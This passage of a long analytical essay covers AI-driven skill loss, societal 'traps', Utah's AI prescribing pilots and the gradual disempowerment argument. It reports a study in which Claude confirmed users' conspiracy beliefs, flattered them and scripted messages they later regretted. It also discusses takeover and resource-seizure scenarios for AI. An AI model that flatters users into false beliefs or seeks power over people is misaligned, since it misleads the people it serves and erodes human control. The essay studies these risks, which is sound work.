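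For an organisation, newcomers never learning a skill could matter more than existing staff forgetting it. Suppose that 5% of the people in a profession retire each year and that every newcomer learns to work only with AI. After ten years 60% of the profession can still work unaided, after 14 years about half can, and after 30 years about one in five, even though nobody has lost any skill. The trap becomes harder to leave over time because more people need retraining and fewer can teach them. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the same loss of practised judgement could one day uninvent the bomb, even if the written records survived.

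Airlines have used automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' control handling and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If AI has the same effect, office workers are likely to lose judgement before routine technique, and they would find that loss hard to notice. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent users of AI report spending less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. Researchers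 could therefore look for fading skill in searching and writing, but they would have to test people rather than ask them, because programmers judged their own speed so badly.

At least one company has partly reversed its replacement of workers with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had made its service worse, and that the firm was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the AI. Klarna could hire again because many people still know how to answer customers' questions and new staff can be trained quickly. A hospital would need a decade or more to replace an entire generation of specialists.

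### A technology people gave up

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have ended nearly 99% of the trade in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The knowledge needed to make these gases is still in chemistry books, and some people have used it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

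A few factories could cheat because the knowledge of how to make these gases was permanent, but the world did not become dependent on them again. Customers wanted cold food and foam insulation, and other chemicals supplied both. People could also measure the harm in the open air without the producers' permission. Even so, about six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication.

AI differs in both respects. The main substitute for an AI system that does people's work is people, so lost skills matter much more here than surviving knowledge. Air sampling also cannot reveal which decisions an AI has made. Size and electricity use reveal large data centres, but not a copied model running on a private server. A society could still stop relying on AI for a given activity without erasing knowledge of the technology, as long as it kept people who could do the work and could tell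 whether the rule was working.

### The phase in late 2026

On this evidence, AI has entered the masking phase while scaling continues. The group's range of 2–3 still covers it, but 3 now fits chatbots and agents better. Robots have also spread widely, but little about them is masked, because everyone can see when a failed welding robot stops a production line.

The clearest sign that trapping had begun would be a failed attempt to stop using AI. A government, hospital system or large company would have to recognise serious harm from an AI system, decide to stop using it, and then either be unable to stop or resume within months because the staff, skills or alternatives no longer existed. An organisation that kept using the system because the benefits still outweighed the harm would not count. By the group's definition of an Anthropocene trap, such failures would also have to occur on several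 continents. Klarna returned to human agents and OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so both companies reversed course, though neither case was a hard test of their ability to do so.

The Polish centres could test whether their doctors are trapped, without waiting for a failure, by switching off the AI for six months and tracking the detection rate with a similar mix of patients and workload. If the rate rose from 22% back towards 28%, the doctors would have been dependent on the AI but not trapped. If it stayed at 22% despite retraining, that would be a first local sign of the last phase. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, the centres would need about 800 examinations in each period, roughly the number they did in three months before the AI arrived.

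## What could get a society out of the trap

Switching off an AI for six months would show whether doctors can still work without it, but someone has to want to know and be able to act on the result. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues use "evolvability" for mental and social abilities like these, which let a society change itself on purpose. Biologists use the word for an organism's ability to evolve in response to new circumstances. Animals escape evolutionary traps through genetic change or learning, and the group asks how people could do so deliberately.

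### The five parts of evolvability

The 2023 paper divides evolvability into five parts and illustrates them with sustainability policy. It gives no examples from AI, so the AI examples below are additions.

Recognising a trap includes setting a goal for leaving it. The group discusses the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that United Nations members adopted in 2015. Critics say that the goals are short-term and lack clear priorities. Countries can also confuse relative goals, such as polluting less than last year, with absolute ones, such as staying below a safe limit, and they face no penalty for doing nothing. A hospital could make the same mistake by promising to use AI "more responsibly", because nobody could tell when it had failed. It could set a target that anyone can check by requiring its doctors to find adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies done without AI. The Polish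 centres, at 22.4%, would have missed that target.

Such a target is useless without measurement and foresight. The group notes that researchers have developed better measures of well-being, but institutions still rely on the conventional ones. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims could have its staff decide a random 2% of them before seeing the AI's answer. The comparison would reveal some of the AI's errors and show whether the staff could still do the job. If the office also knew when people planned to retire, it could estimate when it would have too few staff able to assess claims themselves.

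Reorganising and innovating means rebuilding or closing institutions that keep a society in a trap, and finding new solutions. The group cites the Bretton Woods institutions, chiefly the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which it thinks have focused too much on economic growth. It favours new social practices and nature-based solutions, and warns that geoengineering could make the technology traps worse. With AI, a social solution might be to delay trainees' use of it. For example, a medical school could have future radiologists read their first few thousand scans unaided. Training would take longer, but the hospital would have specialists who could work if the AI failed.

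Preparing for surprise requires variety, spare capacity and designs that people can quickly rearrange. The group also recommends no-regrets policies, which are worth having even if the feared event never happens. For example, staff at an emergency call centre whose AI ranks calls by urgency could practise ranking them by hand one evening a month. They wouldn't need to predict how the AI might fail, and the practice would also help in a power cut. Buying a second AI as a backup might help less, because two systems trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

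The last part is navigating conflict. The group suggests that coalitions of willing states and companies can change the incentives while governments argue over a global agreement. After the Medicare breach, Australia could demand faster warnings from AI companies on its own, but a company might decide it could do without one medium-sized market. It would find it much harder to refuse 20 countries that required a warning within three days as a condition of doing business. The group also hopes that shared stories will help people cooperate worldwide, with the Earth as a common friend and the hostility of outer space as a common enemy. Such stories seem less useful for AI, where the main rivals are other countries and companies.

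This list describes the abilities of a society that is good at avoiding traps, but not how a society that lacks those abilities could acquire them. A trap may itself make that harder. A government preoccupied with the next election, for instance, is unlikely to pay for foresight.

### How traps and capacities affect each other

In 2026 Søgaard Jørgensen, Louis Delannoy and four colleagues published a follow-up study of this problem in the journal *Global Sustainability*. They took 23 capacities from earlier research on resilience. Fourteen are adaptive, meaning they help a society cope with change, as when people remember how they got through the last crisis. The other nine are transformative and help it change direction, for example by building a coalition for reform.

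Two of the researchers judged all 322 pairs of a capacity and a trap and wrote a short reason for each judgement. A third reviewed their work, and the three settled disagreements by discussion. They counted only direct effects and concentrated on three relations. The pair counts in the table are sums from Globaia's lists for the individual traps, and they match the study's published totals and percentages.

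| Relation | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed | The capacity could help prevent or control the trap | Institutions of the right size could limit overconsumption | 23 |
| Threat | The trap could weaken the capacity | International division makes it harder for reforms to spread | 10 |
| Coevolutionary race | Each could weaken the other | Learning corrects misinformation, and misinformation hinders learning | 23 |

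Ten of the 14 traps together threaten 18 capacities, including all nine transformative ones. Every trap except overshoot has at least one capacity that could help against it.

Races make up 70% of the cases in which a trap weakens a capacity, so a society can usually still use that capacity to fight the trap. But it may have to act early, while the capacity still works. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran*, a news article about the study, describes this as "running to stay in place".

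These counts are rough and, like the matrix of interactions between traps, leave out the size of the effects. The abstract of an earlier version, *Navigating the polycrisis*, put the number of threatened capacities at 17, so the judgements shifted a little between drafts. Some of the study's six authors had helped draw up the lists of traps or capacities, and outsiders might see different links.

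### One capacity against technological autonomy

Only one of the 23 capacities directly addresses technological autonomy, compared with an average of 3.3 per trap. Globaia identifies this capacity as selecting innovations. This is consistent with the study's totals, in which selecting innovations addresses six traps. Globaia lists these as all five technology traps and growth-for-growth.

The idea of this capacity comes from *Studying the complexity of change* (Moore, Tjornbo and colleagues, 2014), a study of how societies deliberately transform the way they live with ecosystems. In their account, people first try out new ideas in protected settings, then select the ones that deserve more money, thought and public support, which then spread. Selection depends on learning how the trials went. Moore and colleagues warn that reformers often skip selection and spread their resources too thinly,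 and that people with power tend to dominate the choice.

The study does not show that societies have only one defence against harmful automation. The coders worked mainly from brief descriptions, and the 2023 paper's table describes this trap in a single sentence, so they could easily have missed ways in which people already manage automation. The study counts learning, meaning evaluating trials and sharing the results, as a defence against chemical pollution and existential technology but not against technological autonomy. Yet evaluating trials is just as useful for a new AI system as for a new pesticide, and selection would be guesswork without it.

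The result also depends on how unclear cases are counted. Globaia marks three more capacities as ambiguous for this trap: making sense of what is wrong, envisioning alternatives, and combining different kinds of knowledge. AI could help or hinder all three. Counting them as addressing the trap would raise its total from one to four, slightly above the average.

People can know ways to address a trap even when its count is low. Overshoot scores zero, although governments know several ways to reduce carbon emissions. The study also found that ten capacities could help prevent traps in general, and these could be useful against AI. Globaia's lists don't link learning from crises to any particular trap, yet airlines have become much safer by investigating crashes.

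The capacities come mostly from small and medium-sized case studies, many about fisheries, forests and farmland. People who share a lake can see its condition and meet its other users, but someone whose loan application was rejected by an AI may not know that an AI was involved or who else it rejected. The study acknowledges that researchers still need to look for capacities that work on a large scale, and according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the researchers are unsure whether the present ones are enough for rapidly changing technology. Aviation safety and drug regulation would be good places to look, since both deal with complicated products used worldwide.

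More worryingly, the coders may have missed threats. Globaia lists no capacity that technological autonomy undermines, but the studies of Polish doctors and of programmers learning with an AI assistant suggest that AI can weaken skills. If it weakens the expertise that people need to judge AI, then this trap too erodes the capacity to select innovations, and a society has to build that capacity faster than the trap erodes it.

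### Selecting innovations in Utah

Utah has a programme for trying out AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a private company, began a pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service costs from $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

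Physicians' checks loosen in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

An earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may act alone in that class. Nolla's AI may act alone after 100 patients, although starting a treatment requires a diagnosis and renewing one mostly relies on a diagnosis a doctor has already made. The lower number is defensible because acne creams seldom do serious harm.

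The terms are stricter than those for most new software. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to 12 months unless the parties extend it, and allows Nolla to use it only for the service the company proposed. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI's output causes. It must report to the state and share data, stripped of personal details, with outside auditors the state has vetted. It may not sell patients' data or advertise the agreement as a state endorsement.

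Several of these terms help keep a trap from forming. Because the permission expires, the activity it covers stops unless someone decides to continue it. Reporting gives the state evidence that would otherwise stay with the company. Such evidence was missing in the Medicare breach. Liability gives the company a reason to look for mistakes before patients find them.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the general approach. When the Doctronic pilot began, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine also takes "judgment, context, and accountability". The liability rule partly addresses accountability. A pilot can test whether the AI has enough judgement, and a short list of acne creams is a sensible place to start.

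### What the pilot selects for

A physician who reviews an AI's prescription mainly learns whether the AI made a choice the physician would accept. Drug Topics (2026) expects the rate of agreement between the AI and physicians in the Doctronic pilot, along with feedback from pharmacists, to influence future laws. Such a pilot therefore selects for systems that agree with doctors on routine cases, cost no more than patients will pay, and cause no harm that shows up within a year. Those are good qualities, but agreement does not show that patients recover. If the AI and the physician both judge from the same photograph, they can both miss what an in-person examination would have revealed.

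The pilot also tests only one option. Moore and colleagues describe selection as a choice among competing ideas, which they stress can be social practices as well as technical products. Utah could, for example, let pharmacists prescribe the same creams, which might be just as convenient and would help people keep the skill. A fair test would assign willing patients at random to the AI, a pharmacist or an online doctor and compare their skin after three months.

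The programme's design makes such a comparison unlikely, because a company applies for an exemption and submits its own proposal and safety protocol. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that for health care pilots the state consults practising specialists and public health experts, rather than simply accepting what companies submit, and reports what it learns to the legislature. Even so, nobody applies to test an idea that no company expects to profit from. This is a mild form of the problem Moore and colleagues warn about, because those with money to invest decide what gets tested.

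### What it would miss at global scale

Rare mistakes are the simplest example. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with one patient in 1,000, and physicians recognise every mistake they see. The chance that the first 500 patients include at least one such case is about 39%. If physicians found no mistakes in those 500, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. A mistake with one patient in 1,000 is a small problem for a local service, but if ten million people used the same AI, it would affect 10,000 of them. The weekly samples would eventually reveal such a mistake, but they would reveal it much sooner if states and countries combined their results.

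Mistakes would also tend to happen together. Doctors differ in their habits, so one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. An AI that missed a rash because it looks different on dark skin would repeat the mistake wherever people used it. A faulty update could affect everyone on the same day.

Some harm would fall on people outside the pilot. For example, if the list of treatments included an antibiotic cream, reviews of individual prescriptions would not detect any resistance the cream encouraged, because each prescription could be reasonable on its own.

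A one-year pilot with a few hundred patients also can't reveal much about lost skills. Utah's doctors will keep treating acne as usual, so anyone the AI fails can see one of them. After 20 years of worldwide use, many family doctors might never have learned to treat it, and the records might not show how much skill had been lost. According to Drug Topics, in the later phases of the Doctronic pilot the AI decides by itself but a company physician is still listed as the prescriber, so someone studying the prescriptions later could mistake the AI's decisions for a doctor's.

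Utah cannot control how other states adapt its programme. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state rules and presents the pilot programmes in Utah and Texas as possible models for others. Another state could copy the permission but leave out the liability rule or the audits. Companies would then have a reason to move there, and Utah would have a reason to relax its own terms. If the least careful state determined which innovations the others used, careful selection in Utah would do little to get a society out of the trap.

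To test how hard it would be to stop using the AI, Utah could have Nolla pause it for two weeks in the eleventh month and record how many patients got treatment elsewhere, how long they waited and what they paid. With a few hundred acne patients, the pause would probably go smoothly. The state could make any extension conditional on repeating the pause each time the number of users grew tenfold, and refuse further growth if patients could no longer find someone to treat them.

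## How gradual disempowerment is supposed to work

Utah would insist on such tests only if its officials had reason to care what happens to patients. They do now, because patients vote, pay taxes and do much of the work that keeps the state running. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly remove such reasons from every large institution. They released a long version in January 2025 and published a shorter one at a machine learning conference that July.

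In gradual disempowerment, organisations replace people with AI one task at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until institutions no longer need people and stop serving them. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, an AI system suddenly escapes human control or seizes power, but this process doesn't require any system to plot against anyone.

### The argument step by step

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people control them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human work and thought.
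2. AI can increasingly replace that work and thought.
3. Competition rewards organisations that make the replacement, including those whose leaders would rather not.
4. As institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions have less reason to serve people.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

If all five steps hold, people could permanently lose influence over the systems they live in. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe because humanity would no longer decide its own future.

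People have influence through their work, but it is easy to overlook because they seldom have to use it. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Icelandic women used it by stopping work for a day, both in their jobs and at home. Many schools and businesses closed, and the following year parliament passed a law on gender equality. If machines had been able to do the women's work, the strike would have been much easier to ignore.

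The argument only requires that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, which is plausible but hard to measure. Dependence can't be the whole reason, since many governments pay for the care of citizens who will never work.

The third step is more open to doubt. Imagine two companies of equal size that both use AI. The first tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible. The second gives the same instruction but keeps people in charge by having managers read and discuss every proposal. If the delay makes the second company shrink by 1% a week relative to the first, it will be 59% as large as the first after a year and 35% as large after two. If the first company then buys or ruins the second, people will have lost control of the company that survives.

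But many companies survive for decades while growing more slowly than their competitors, and human checks prevent expensive mistakes. The third step is most convincing where falling behind can be fatal, as in war, and least convincing where the law protects slower competitors.

### The economy

Most people depend on wages, their own or a relative's, and companies decide what to make based on what people buy. If AI did most work more cheaply, wages would fall, and companies would earn more by supplying whoever still had money, including other automated companies. When earlier machines took over jobs, people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think this may not be possible with AI, because it could learn the new jobs too.

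They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities, for instance because data centres push up the price of land and electricity.

Companies would also lose employees who can object. A purchasing manager who learns that the cheapest supplier is poisoning a river can refuse to renew the contract. An AI instructed to minimise costs within the law would probably renew it. The misalignment would lie in the company, whose interest in low costs already conflicted with other people's interest in clean water. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such conflicts worse by pursuing an institution's existing aims more effectively.

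### Culture

Until recently, songs, news reports and ideologies depended on people to create and spread them, which limited how harmful they could become. A belief that ruined everyone who held it soon lost its believers, and a society that adopted it produced less than its rivals. If AI can both create culture and do the work people now do, that limit disappears. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical commentary, accepts this point.

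AI can also replace people as companions. Friends influence one another's opinions and notice when one of them is making a mistake. A person who talks mainly to a chatbot loses some of that influence and attention, and the company behind the chatbot may earn more the harder users find it to stop talking to it.

According to the commentary, culture probably wouldn't drift far as long as people have most of the money. AI might supply nearly everything they read and watch, but they would still choose from what was on offer. Those who chose badly would visibly do worse, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

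Culture also shapes what people want, which weakens this objection. A generation that grew up with AI companions might not see a life spent mostly with them as a failure, and so would have no reason to copy anyone else. The objection works better for harms that people recognise as they happen, such as an addiction that makes someone lose their job.

### The state

Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they know these people can refuse to cooperate. Police may disobey an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and a clerk may leak a secret plan. A ruler with automated police and clerks would have less reason to fear disobedience or leaks.

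*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state that relies on AI revenue to a rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. Such a government has less reason to educate its people or listen to them. The paper says most people in its examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in "abject poverty". That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend much of their oil income on public jobs, subsidies and health care.

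The comparison is stronger for political influence than for poverty, because citizens cannot vote their rulers out in either country. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that well-established institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, at least while it still needs people for most other things.

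The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies commonly use to set prices. It urges governments to introduce the tax early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The revenue could replace lost income tax and pay for benefits. But the tax would also make governments depend on revenue from AI, which is the danger in the comparison with oil states. A government could reduce this danger by paying part of the money directly to citizens, as Alaska does with some of its oil wealth. Those payments could still be cut, as they were in 2016, when Alaska's governor halved them after oil revenue fell.

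### How one loss leads to another

People who lose out in one area can often get help in another. Workers whose employer treats them badly can go to court, vote for a party that promises better laws, or win over the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all these defences at once, because economic power influences politics and culture, and culture influences how people vote and spend.

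For example, if a country automated its lorries, drivers could no longer stop deliveries by going on strike. The government might collect more tax from the haulage companies than it did from the drivers, and so pay more attention to the companies. The drivers would have to make their case to the public through feeds and chatbots whose owners also sell automation. They could probably cope with any one of these changes, but all three together would leave them few ways to resist.

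The same connections could also help people. Citizens who still have votes can tax automated companies and spend the money on independent journalism or retraining. Since people start out in control of all three areas, success in one could help them keep control of the others. The argument works only if competition favours replacing people in all three areas, and does so strongly enough to overcome their resistance.

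Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". People without power have often gained it by withholding something that others needed, such as labour, taxes or obedience. If nobody needs these things, people have nothing to withhold. By then, few people might understand the systems that supply their food and electricity, so switching off the AI could be as dangerous as leaving it on. Because the loss would be gradual, people might also not recognise their last chance to prevent it.

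This reasoning applies only once the replacement is nearly complete. As long as a few thousand people still do something essential, such as maintaining power stations, they have considerable bargaining power, although they might use it for themselves rather than for everyone.

### The proposed remedies

In the long version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues first suggest that researchers could track workers' share of national income and how many important decisions AI makes, so that governments would notice a loss of influence while they could still act.

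They also suggest limits on AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict which assets AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue to help people participate in the economy. A country that did this alone might fall behind others, so the stricter limits would probably need international agreement.

Other proposals would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests in negotiations too quick or complicated for that person to follow. The final proposal is research into how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with people.

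Measurement is the easiest place to start because it takes few resources and would be useful even if the argument turned out to be wrong. Research on the problem is still at a very early stage. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the problem as potentially very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

### Ownership and votes

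People may stop earning wages without losing their property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that income from an automated economy would go to the owners of the machines, who would be people. If AI systems received no wages, the owners would keep all of that income. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from ever more copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. The commentary concedes that a small minority would own most of the wealth, and therefore predicts extreme concentration of power among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Its guess is that the disempowerment of everyone despite properly aligned AI models is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned models.

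Ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and people who cannot work depend on that state more because they cannot earn back what they lose. A pensioner who loses a pension, for example, may have nothing to live on. If nearly everyone lived on investments or benefits, a government that stopped protecting those incomes could leave most of the population destitute.

People could become relatively powerless even if their property is secure. Suppose they own 90% of all wealth, and the other 10% belongs to automated organisations that pay nothing to anyone. All wealth earns 10% a year. The organisations reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 10% a year, while people spend part of their return and their wealth grows by only 6%.

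| After | People's wealth, compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 times | 90% |
| 59 years | 31 times | 50% |
| 100 years | 339 times | 18% |

After a century, people are 339 times richer, but total wealth has grown about 1,680-fold. If land prices have kept pace with total wealth, people's money buys only a fifth as much land as before. They would be well off in most ways but could still lose their homes to higher bidders.

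The result depends on the 10% that belongs to nobody. If people owned those organisations too, the reinvested profits would be theirs and their share would stay at 100%. Whether AI systems or self-running organisations can hold wealth for themselves is therefore one of the most important questions in this dispute, and lawmakers can decide it.

Economic growth might also make people so rich that they could live well on a tiny share of output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this hope with a formal model of an AI and people who depend on each other. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them the share they need only while that share is smaller than what the AI would lose without their help plus what it would lose in a conflict with them. Suppose people need 5% of what the AI can produce, and the AI would lose 4% without their help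 and 3% in a conflict. They are safe because the losses add up to 7%. If the AI comes to need their help less, so that the 4% falls to 1%, the losses add up to only 4% and people are no longer safe.

Growth lowers the share that people need, but it can also make both costs small compared with what the AI produces. Laws help as long as they keep the cost of conflict high. In this model, however, enforcing laws against a very capable AI requires either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint built into the first one. Legal protection therefore still depends on alignment.

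This conclusion requires an AI that wants the resources people have, which is likely, according to the paper, if the AI's goals are insatiable. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker assumption, since in their account AI models can do as their operators ask. One could replace the AI in the model with a group of automated companies that always seek more land and energy, but would then have to explain why the companies' human owners let them take these from other people, or from the owners themselves. In another of the paper's examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent. That fits the sceptical commentary's prediction that a few people would keep their power while most lost it.

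*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation through which the law could identify AI agents and hold someone liable for what they do. One objection is that such corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. The paper answers that the remedies are political, because people will keep the power to vote, which doesn't depend on wealth, and to elect representatives and regulate AI.

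A formal power can survive long after it stops having an effect. A British monarch can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. Voters could likewise keep electing representatives who approve whatever laws their AI systems draft because nobody in parliament can follow the details.

The comparison with the monarchy is also partly reassuring. British kings lost power through open conflict as well as inattention. Parliament's supporters, who had armies and money, beheaded one king in 1649 and drove out another in 1688. Such conflict is closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Votes are therefore a real protection, but they depend on officials, judges and soldiers who will act on the result. Automating those jobs would endanger elections more than automating office or factory work.

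### AI systems loyal to their users

If everyone had an honest and highly capable AI adviser, it could warn them before they gave up too much control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this to the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would want to keep their power, and their advisers would tell them if they were about to lose it. Since these leaders deal with one another repeatedly, they could also reward cooperation and punish cheating. The commentary adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

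Good advice doesn't solve every problem of cooperation. Two countries in an arms race may both learn from their advisers that they would be safer if they both stopped, yet each may still refuse to stop first. Cleverer advisers could also find new ways to cheat as well as new ways to detect cheating. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, considers it an open question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

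The most influential AI systems may also be loyal to organisations rather than to individuals. A ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, and other officials might have made sure that it would refuse to help a minister act against the ministry's interests. This is a sensible safeguard against a corrupt minister, but it could also make the institution less responsive to everyone in it. If the AI instead obeyed the minister personally, the minister would have far more power than ministers have now.

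People also have to want advisers that tell them unwelcome truths. The commentary itself describes a future in which many people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Companies supply it, and those who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. Researchers can test this reply more easily today than the others.

The objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, since a few leaders with honest advisers have the motive and the means to keep theirs. It is much weaker against the claim that ordinary people would lose power, since they may receive an accurate warning and be unable to act on it.

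### Measuring disempowerment in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI assistant was weakening its users' control over their own lives, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

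They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead this person about which species live there, pressure them into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but this does not disempower them because satellite navigation gets them where they want to go.

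A conversation seldom reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mainly measured potential for disempowerment. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. A severe rating for beliefs could mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret.

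| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

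In some conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users when to send them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, users asked Claude to confirm what they already believed, it did, and they built on the answer.

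User ratings support the worry about flattering advisers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. Companies often use human preferences to train AI, so a model could learn to please people in ways that harm them. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test an Anthropic model that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not clearly increase or reduce disempowering replies.

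Conversations with Claude that users rated showed more potential for disempowerment in late 2025 than a year earlier, with a sharp rise around June. The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

The exact rates deserve some caution. When the researchers checked the classifier against human judgements, over 95% of its ratings were within one level, but a classifier that called every moderate case severe would also pass that test. They examined each conversation separately, so they missed people who regretted their actions later. They also didn't compare the conversations with human advice, and friends also confirm one another's suspicions and help write messages to former partners.

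These findings concern individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns institutions. To connect the two, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI directly. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less well, a growing share of economic and cultural work will fit human values poorly. The study doesn't test this, but it does show that people sometimes welcome a loss of control, which makes it less safe to assume that they would demand honest advisers.

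### Measuring replacement at work

Payroll records provide better evidence on whether AI replaces people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared changes in employment after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

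Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. They found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on earnings and hours, and ruled out effects larger than 1%. Their data ended in 2024 and covered people who already had jobs, so they could have missed companies that hired fewer beginners.

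Both studies test the early steps of the argument, in which AI replaces human work, but not whether employers or governments then become less responsive to people. A country could lose many junior office jobs while its workers kept most of their bargaining power, because it still needed nurses, builders and experienced staff. A lasting fall in workers' share of national income in the industries and countries that adopt AI fastest would be stronger evidence, especially if governments there also became less responsive to voters.

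### Accumulating and interacting harms

Two other accounts describe a catastrophe without a sudden AI takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the conventional picture, in which a superintelligent system causes a single overwhelming event. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which researchers usually discuss as ethical or social problems. These harms gradually weaken a society's ability to recover until they pass a critical threshold, after which a shock that the society could once have survived leads to an irreversible collapse.

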